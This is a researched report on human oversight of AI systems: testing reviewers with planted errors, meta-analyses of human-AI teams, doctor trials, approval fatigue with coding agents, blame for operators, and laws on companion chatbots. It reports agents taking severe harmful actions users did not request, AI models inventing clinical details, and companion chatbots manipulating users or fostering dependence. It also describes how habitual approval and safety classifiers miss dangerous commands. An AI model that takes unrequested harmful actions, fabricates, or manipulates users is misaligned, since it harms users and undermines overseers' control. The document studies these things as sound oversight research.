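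Review looks more effective when more of the decisions are wrong, even if the officers behave exactly the same. If officers catch 60% of wrong decisions and overturn 2% of right ones, review cuts the share of wrong decisions from 50% to 21%, or from 15% to 7.7%. If only 2.5% of decisions are wrong to begin with, review raises the share to about 3%, because there are so many right decisions to overturn. Review by these officers reduces errors only when more than about 3.2% of decisions are wrong.

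The lender's 8,000 confident cases have an error rate of 2.5%. A test in which half the files were wrong would suggest that officers should review those cases too. That review might add errors, although officers would probably overturn fewer right decisions when errors are rare. The safest rule is to give the planted files the same error rate as the cases they represent, which for the hard cases means 15 wrong files for every 85 right ones. By that standard, the lender's test was slightly strict for the hard cases and far too generous for the confident ones.

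At ten minutes a file, the 2,000 test cases take 333 hours to review, the same as a normal week's files. The lender could spread them over ten weeks at 200 a week, but each week would then contain only 20 planted errors. The margin of error would be about 21 percentage points, so a single bad week would mean little. Even the results of two full tests have to differ by roughly 10 points before the lender can conclude that its officers' performance has changed.

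Langer and colleagues list system updates and staff changes as possible times to test again. An update can matter even if it hardly changes the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

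### Timing the stop and following the overrides

A test of the stop function should start timing when the fault begins, because pressing the button is usually the quickest step. The lender's system decides about 200 cases an hour without an officer. If someone takes 30 minutes to notice a fault and the system takes 2 minutes to halt, about 107 decisions go out, 100 of them before anyone presses the button. The lender can rehearse this on a copy of the system that sends no real letters, by feeding in a batch in which the refusal rate suddenly doubles. It should not warn the officers on duty, and it should stop timing when the last letter would have left the building, not when the screen shows "stopped".

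An override can fail without anyone noticing, so the tester has to check both the officer's screen and the loan account, then check again a week later in case an overnight process has restored the refusal. If all 156 overrides in the lender's test hold, the lender can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of overrides fail in general.

### What would convince an auditor

Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can defend almost any oversight arrangement after the fact as the best possible one. A lender can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which result would count as failure and how it would respond. For example, it might commit to halving the officers' caseload if they catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

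The template by Gaube and colleagues covers the rest of the arrangement, including who oversees what, with what authority, based on which signals and by which decision rules. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A completed template describes only how the oversight should work, so an auditor also needs records of how it did work. Those records can also show when overseers approved outputs without reviewing them.

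| Record | What it lets an auditor check | A sign of approval without review |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan with a date and a pass mark | Whether the lender set its standard in advance | A pass mark that first appears in the results |
| Catches and wrong overturns, by type of error and group of applicants | Whether officers miss one kind of error or fail one group | A single override rate for everything |
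| Time spent on each case and the documents opened | Whether the officer could have read the file | Approvals within seconds, or equal times for easy and hard files |
| The system's proposal, the officer's decision and the reason | Where and why they differ | The same reason pasted into hundreds of files |
| Overrides traced to the loan account | Whether they took effect | Refusals that came back |
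| Stop rehearsals, including failed ones | How many decisions got out | Only announced rehearsals, all of them successful |

None of these signs is proof that oversight is failing, since careful officers also agree with an accurate system and some files take seconds to read. The evidence is much stronger when officers approve planted errors as quickly as correct decisions.

Results for a single group of applicants also call for caution. If 40 of the 200 planted errors concern people with short credit histories, the catch rate for that group has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

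Reviewers can take some shortcuts that their records don't reveal. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who grade answers for OpenAI lost the work because they had used AI to do it. A loan officer who pastes files into a chatbot would produce varied, well-written reasons at a plausible pace. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers need a record of the agent's actions, because a record of its predictions would not show what it did.

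### The charge that oversight exists on paper

Governments often require human review without asking for any of this evidence. Keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). The best-known criticism of such rules is Green's review of 41 policies.

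Green sorts the policies into three approaches: restricting decisions that rest solely on automation, stressing the official's freedom to depart from the algorithm, and requiring the official's involvement to be meaningful. He thinks people cannot reliably do what any of the three requires, so the policies let vendors and agencies escape blame for faulty algorithms. He also doubts that overrides are a sign of good oversight. Some regulators treat a decision as having no human review if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, but as the lender's figures show, officers could satisfy such a regulator by overriding at random.

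Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. A welfare office would have to run something like the lender's test before the first real case, and drop the system or redesign the oversight if the reviewers failed. This would slow agencies down. Public approval makes less sense for a private lender than for a government, but the demand for evidence applies equally well to both.

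In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, modelled on greenwashing, for using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without explaining what the human does or achieves. They see a legal incentive for it, since a company that can point to a human may escape the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. Anyone who meets the phrase should ask whether it refers to training the system or making decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and what evidence supports it. Wilson and colleagues consider it likely to be humanwashing if a person takes part in decisions with no evident effect.

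The questions are good, and an auditor could use them now. But the paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common the practice is. It relies on a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison. A lender whose officers cut errors from 15% to 7.7% has gained from review even if another arrangement would have done better. The survey also found that where people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone, which is a reason to send officers only the cases the system handles poorly.

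### The defence of imperfect oversight

Some evidence from real work favours the overseers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A tool gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call that it marked as mandatory to investigate. After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been distorting some of the scores. The fault had accidentally created the test that a lender has to set up deliberately.

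Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low because of the fault, and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff had mostly found families with a real need.

They did less well with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it should not have marked. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this. The study also judged the staff against the score the tool should have shown, which is only an estimate of the risk to a child.

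De-Arteaga and colleagues think that two conditions helped. Staff could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. Staff who join later will not have that experience, so the same office could do worse in five years with the same tool and rules.

These findings count against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not refute Green's proposal, since the hotline study is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. They suggest that a failed test should prompt questions about what the overseers could see and had practised before anyone concludes that people cannot do the task. The study was possible only because the county disclosed the fault and still had the scores its staff had seen. A lender that overwrites the old scores when it repairs a fault loses a more realistic test than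 it could create by planting faults.

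## What human approval costs and what it prevents

The Allegheny hotline staff could make up for a faulty tool partly because they knew the work and could open the original records. Many approvers have neither advantage, and their approval can make decisions worse than the system's own. To predict whether approval will help, a designer needs to know how well people and the system each perform alone and how well they perform together.

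### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is close to an approval step. To compare tests with different scales, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The combinations beat people working alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

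The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does (*g* = −0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain that could be due to chance (*g* = 0.19). Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more than the type of task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both effects with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

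| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. That would explain the results in the table, though they did not test it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The intervals from the 2024 and 2026 analyses overlap,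 so the shortfall may not have grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too.

These averages may understate what practised approvers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found that most gave participants no chance to learn from outcomes. It also found tentative evidence of better results where participants did get feedback.

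### Trials with doctors

Medicine is a good place to test human approval, because the law generally requires a licensed professional to take responsibility for a diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them medical advice. It writes up the case and drafts a message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician then edits the draft and signs it, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

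In 60 scenarios with patient actors, the physicians' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. The effect on treatment plans was smaller. Some edits helped in ways that a diagnosis score does not measure, such as sending a patient to more urgent care or deleting invented details. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

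Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who worked in an unfamiliar format. But Google built the system on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long surpassed. With a better model, a physician has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to make a correct answer wrong.

A 2024 trial with GPT-4 suggests the same problem. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and those with the model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that this comparison was exploratory. The same review describes a trial in which 92 physicians planned treatment instead of diagnosing. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points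 and added about two minutes to each case.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Kenya, shows that approvers can also reject good advice. It covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, where about half of the 103 clinicians had a language model checking their notes as they worked. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others, and after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, and the experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' responses were unjustified.

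Specialists with full patient records did better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients' records, with and without an AI. Their assessments contained significant errors in 13.1% of cases with the AI and 24.3% without it. The trial did not measure what the cardiologists added to the AI's own answers, but their comments give some idea. They reported a probably significant invention by the AI in 6.5% of cases, though they could report only the inventions they noticed. In one of these cases, the AI withdrew a made-up heart abnormality when a cardiologist questioned it.

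### Approval fatigue in software work

Agents ask for approval far more often than a diagnostic system does, and the best data on the burden this creates come from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Review of finished code has a similar problem. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code.

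*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

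The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Either the lost reviews had prevented few problems, or they had prevented problems that don't lead to reversals, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He and colleagues say that their measures could miss defects and maintenance problems. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, which adds work for the people with the least time.

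Human approval does not always slow work down. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, perhaps because the changes were smaller or were reviewed less thoroughly. In popular open-source projects, 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), although maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between AI-written and other changes in the same group of AI projects. People typically reviewed the AI-written changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

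### How users loosen the controls

Users also loosen the controls themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

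Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because the user already had what they needed. Among Anthropic's business customers, the share of agent actions with some human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample of nearly a million. The company used its own model to classify the actions and could not see checks that customers made elsewhere.

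By August, Anthropic had stronger evidence that users were approving by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each used the agent for a coding task in which one of its requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

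An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had let through, so adding human review after the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. Its data from real use are consistent with the test but cover only sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

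### A brake on rare disasters

Even a poor approver can be worth having if the possible loss is large enough. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *s* the chance that the approver stops it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *k* the cost of reading one request. Approval pays for itself when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and that reading each request takes 30 cents' worth of a developer's time. If the developer has a 13.6% chance of stopping a dangerous command, approval pays when the command would cause a loss of more than about 22,000 euros. If that chance falls to 5% late in a session, the loss must exceed 60,000 euros. If a classifier screens requests first and the developer adds only 6 catches in 1,053, the loss must exceed about 530,000 euros.

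This is a reason to ask for approval rarely and to reserve it for actions that could cause very large losses. The gap in rejection rates, 39% for plans and 3% for single commands, also suggests asking about plans rather than commands, since people seem to judge plans more critically. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show that they notice dangerous plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who approves selectively. He lets the classifier handle all his own coding but checks by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

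### Knowledge, appeal and legitimacy

An approver may know something about a case that the AI does not. In the cardiology trial, the AI saw two conflicting measurements of a patient's heart function and concluded that one was wrong. A cardiologist read the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests, information the AI did not have. This kind of knowledge helps only if the approver has time to use it, and the advantage disappears once the system has the same data.

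Approval can also give the people affected someone to appeal to, but people can appeal decisions that no one approved beforehand. A lender could issue decisions automatically and have an officer hear every complaint. An officer who has not already signed the refusal may be a better judge of the complaint. Some appeals challenge the rule rather than the decision in one case, and someone who approves one case at a time has no power to change the rule. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on drone swarms in disaster response, gives the example of a community that challenges how a system assigns triage categories.

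Human approval may make a grave decision more legitimate, since people may accept such a decision only if a person has made it and will answer for it. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite considerable evidence that automation works well in health care, transport and finance. If the human makes outcomes worse, the people affected face more errors in exchange for a sense of legitimacy. A patient might reasonably accept that trade for a decision about ending treatment, but hardly for a routine prescription. A signature also seems to add little legitimacy if the signer did not read the file. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, advise regulators to choose among the many roles a person might play and to regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine. For example, a person whose role is to justify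 decisions to patients needs time with them more than a stop button.

### The case for better design upstream

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, argues that a late human check is often too slow and inconsistent, and that it depends on the same biases the system was meant to correct. One of his examples is a dispatch system that sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. Overriding individual dispatches doesn't fix the cause, which lies in the training data and in how the designers defined risk. An officer who sees one dispatch at a time may not notice the pattern.

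He also applies the argument to contextual knowledge, saying that if responders can recognise a suspicious van from its route, the time and the way it is driven, designers should build those signals into the model so that it applies them consistently. The cardiology case partly supports him, since giving the AI the dates of tests and treatments would help every later patient, but a cardiologist had to find the problem first. Similarly, nobody had designed for the Allegheny fault, and staff were working around it before the county discovered it.

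Upstream design therefore depends on people who can see where the system fails. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that professionals reviewing outputs have repeatedly failed to prevent bias, and argues that they should work with developers on the data and design. She also worries that AI makes professionals less likely to ask their colleagues for advice. According to an opinion article in Digi.no, Thomas Malone, a co-author of both surveys of human–AI combinations, favours setting limits and stop rules in advance rather than adding more approvals.

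A designer could combine the two approaches by requiring approval while a system is new, recording why people reject its outputs, and fixing the causes. As people reject fewer outputs and a larger share of their rejections are mistaken, the designer can limit approval to decisions with severe consequences, where the law allows it. The classifier in Claude Code is an upstream control of this kind, and it outperformed the testers by a wide margin. But it missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had chosen for the test, and people still need to look for dangers that the test didn't include.

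### The moral crumple zone

When approval fails, the approver is the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

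*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how the person overseeing an automated system can be blamed when the system fails. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its automated system failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. When Air France flight 447 crashed, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. The paper expects that if a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, people will blame the nurse who checks its advice for missing the error.

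The concept still applies when the operator is partly to blame. A safety driver may have been careless, and the company may still have put them in a seat where most people's attention would drift. Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to separate the two faults, by looking at how others do in the same position. In it, 910 of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so punishing one of them would do little to prevent the next mistake. If nearly everyone else would have caught the error, the individual bears more of the blame.

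Blaming the approver also weakens the incentive to repair the system, because the company that could fix it does not pay for the harm. *Humans Outside the Loop* notes that contracts often limit the liability of companies that create AI products, and proposes moving liability from people in the loop to the product's designers outside it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility with regard to how effective each kind of arrangement is. Under that approach, a hospital that gave a nurse ten seconds per prescription could not use the nurse's signature as a defence.

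Another proposal, in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, is to share responsibility among everyone involved over the system's life, in a way that others can trace and act on. But sharing can also let people avoid blame, which *Unsafe at any AUC* says can happen when accountability is lost in a complex system. Each kind of failure therefore needs one named party to answer for it. For the prescription, the provider could answer for a warning missing from the screen, the hospital for allowing too little time, and the nurse for ignoring a visible warning despite having time to read it.

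Approvers may not notice that they are in this position. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had an AI limit overseers to six, four, two or one possible intervention. Participants' judgments of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change with the number of options, even when only one was left.

### When to require approval

The table applies to decisions where the law leaves the designer a choice. Several conditions can apply to the same decision. A severe, irreversible decision can justify human approval even when the approver is less accurate than the system on average.

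| Condition | Effect of requiring approval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The approver does the task better than the system | Helps | Bird identification rose from 81% to 90% (Vaccaro and colleagues) |
| The approver has information that the system lacks, and time to use it | Helps | A cardiologist explained two conflicting heart measurements (O’Sullivan and colleagues) |
| Requests are rare and the possible loss is very large | Probably helps | The break-even calculation; users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions (Anthropic) |
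| An automatic check has already screened the requests, and losses are moderate | Roughly neutral, at some cost in time | Testers added 6 catches to the classifier's 937 (Anthropic) |
| The system does the task better, and the approver sees only what it sees | Harms accuracy | Edits worsened 13 diagnoses and improved 4 (Vedadi and colleagues) |
| Dozens of similar requests arrive in a session | Harms if others rely on the approval | Refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% (Anthropic) |
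| The approver takes the blame without the time or power to prevent the failure | Harms the approver, and removes a reason to fix the system | The Uber safety driver (*Unsafe at any AUC*) |

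## Limits on simulated emotion and how to build them

A companion chatbot, one that people talk to for company or affection, makes few decisions that anyone could approve or override. Its influence comes from how it behaves over months of conversation, so confirmation points offer little protection. Lawmakers have begun to regulate that behaviour directly, but their rules often mix four different things.

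### Four things that rules mix

Simulated emotion means a system displaying feelings, affection or personality. Emotion recognition means a system inferring a person's feelings from their face, voice, text or body signals. Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting guilt or fear. Emotional dependence means relying on a system for comfort or company in a way that harms the user or is hard to stop.

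A hypothetical companion app could display emotion, detect it, manipulate a user and make him dependent, all in one evening. It tells him that it missed him, infers from his short replies that he is lonely, and then uses that moment to offer a paid "closer friendship". He cancels dinner with his sister to keep talking. Each of the four also occurs alone. Call-centre software can detect anger in a caller's voice without displaying emotion, and a game character can weep without using any information about the player. A false countdown clock on a shopping site manipulates people without displaying emotion. Someone can also come to depend on a chatbot with a flat, factual manner because it is available at any hour.

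Designers need to distinguish simulated emotion, emotion recognition, manipulation and dependence because each needs different controls. They can limit simulated emotion by changing what the system says, and emotion recognition by changing what data it collects. Whether a message is manipulative depends on its purpose and timing, and dependence can be seen only in how people use the product over time.

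The table sorts six texts by what they target: China's measures on human-like AI interaction, its robot guidelines, the companion chatbot laws of New York and California, the EU AI Act, and a proposal from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights.

| Text | Simulated emotion | Emotion recognition | Manipulation | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Disclosure to all users; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Needed in practice, to notice crises and dependence | Ban, where it leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm them | Ban on inducing it |
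| China's robot guidelines (not binding) | Robots must be recognisable as robots | No specific rule | Safeguards in robots for vulnerable groups | Attachment may not be an optimisation goal |
| New York | Disclosure to all users | Needed to notice suicidal intent | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| California | Disclosure where users could be misled, and to known minors | Needed to notice suicidal intent | No specific rule | Break reminders for known minors |
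| EU AI Act | Disclosure | Ban at work and in education, with exceptions | Ban, where significant harm is likely | No specific rule |
| UK committee's proposal | No specific rule | Ban | Ban on subliminal techniques | No specific rule |

Some of the texts in the emotion recognition column limit recognition and others cannot be followed without it, so a designer who removes every emotion-related feature from a product could break the Chinese and American rules.

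### China's measures on human-like interaction

Five Chinese government bodies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures cover AI services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

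Article 8 bars providers from generating content that encourages or glorifies suicide or self-harm, or that damages a user's dignity and mental health through verbal abuse. Providers also may not cater to users excessively so as to induce dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the measures target manipulation and not emotional expression as such. That reading fits Article 8, but the rules protecting minors go further, because they prohibit a virtual girlfriend for a 16-year-old even if it isn't manipulative.

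Article 10 turns the bans into design duties. Providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. They must deploy these safeguards together with the functions that need them. They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

Many of the details changed after the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft for comment on 27 December.

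| Matter | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally | Only continuing emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools are outside unless they involve it |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other covered services under the age of 14 |
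| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | No such ban; guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings |
| Reminders that it is AI | Pop-ups at first use, at each new login and at signs of dependence | Effective notice to all users; pop-ups at signs of dependence |
| Long sessions | After two hours, a prompt to pause | After every two hours, a prompt to watch the time |
| Leaving | Companionship services must stop on request | All covered services must stop on request and may not hold users back by continuing to talk |
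| Crisis | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help, intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The narrower scope addresses a complaint about the draft. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) pointed out that nearly all public chatbots could have met the draft's definition. The final text still does not exempt a tool merely because it is labelled a study tool. If a pupil confides in a homework helper every night, the interaction is arguably continuing and emotional, and the measures could apply.

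The measures also require a minor mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers must identify underage users and offer a way to complain about mistakes in identification.

Before launching a service, a provider must assess its safety and report to the provincial regulator. It must do so again if the service changes significantly or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check these assessments. Companion robots may also face an expert ethics review, according to 段 and colleagues, because China requires one for human–machine systems that strongly affect people's moods. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts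 to about 30,000 US dollars, so the power to halt a service matters more. The law firm thinks the measures probably do not apply to providers outside China.

### How companies responded

The measures do not forbid adults from creating AI personas, but ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen chatbots ended their custom persona features as the measures took effect. The most popular personas had included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed digital therapists and clones of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) attributes the removals to uncertainty, since regulators had not yet issued detailed compliance standards. ByteDance sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app.

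Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* found gaps in how the rules work in practice. Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the platform "may" require age verification, and minors could register with an adult's ID or phone number. Smaller apps kept their personas running, so users could switch to those apps. The safety assessment covers crisis response, hours of use and users' ages, but has no separate category for emotional dependence. A provider could therefore file a complete report without estimating how many users depend emotionally on its product.

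The legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises unclear definitions and the use of a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. It proposes also considering a user's mental state. That would protect a depressed 35-year-old, whom the special rules for minors and older people miss, but providers would have to identify depressed users.

China's guidelines for intelligent robots bar developers from setting longer use or stronger emotional attachment as optimisation objectives, Global Times reports. The guidelines' rules on human control also call for stop and handover mechanisms. Developers of companion robots must assess how hard users will find it to disengage and give them ways to end the relationship. The rule on objectives is easier to check than a ban on "inducing dependence", because an auditor can look up an objective in the developer's files without having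 to prove a user's state of mind.

### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares both with the Chinese draft. New York requires providers to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person could be misled, but providers must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break. In a five-hour session, an adult in China would get two prompts to watch the time, an adult in New York would get two notices, and an adult in California might get none.

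California and New York both require providers to respond to signs of suicidal intent by referring the user to a crisis service. California also makes providers publish their procedures and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to 15,000 dollars a day, so two days of violations could cost a provider as much as the largest Chinese fine. In California, injured users can sue for their actual losses or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater.

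California's bill originally went further on dependence, requiring independent audits and reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak to justify government intervention, and industry groups opposed the audits as costly. Legislators dropped both requirements. Just Security reports that Oregon and Washington will restrict some manipulative tactics aimed at minors from January 2027, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment.

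### Emotion recognition in the EU and the UK

The EU AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban doesn't cover software that judges someone's mood from the wording of an email. The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect fatigue in lorry drivers.

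Suppose an employer in the EU gives its staff a wellbeing chatbot. If the chatbot infers stress from their voices, it is probably unlawful unless there is a genuine medical or safety reason. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover a chatbot that reads their typed messages, although the messages may reveal just as much and data protection law still applies. The chatbot is also allowed to tell an employee that it is proud of her, as long as she knows it is a machine, so the ban does little to limit simulated emotion. Outside the workplace, European regulators have relied partly on other laws. 段 and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika, a companion app, 5 million euros.

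According to Mondaq, the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed banning "emotional inference" and subliminal techniques, and would settle the details after a public consultation. Mondaq's summary does not mention limiting the ban to workplaces or biometric data. Without a safety exception, such a ban could prevent a chatbot from recognising that a user is suicidal, which New York and California require chatbots to do. A narrower ban on inferring emotions in order to judge people or sell to them would avoid this conflict.

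### AI that seems conscious

In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that developers could soon combine existing techniques into a system with all the outward signs of consciousness. It would speak fluently, remember its user, show empathy and claim experiences of its own. He sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, but he worries that people would believe such a system was. Some would form unhealthy attachments to it, and others would campaign for AI rights, which would further divide society. He therefore wants companies to avoid suggesting that their systems are conscious and to build in moments that break the illusion.

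His proposal would also help with oversight, because a person who believes that a system suffers may hesitate to switch it off.

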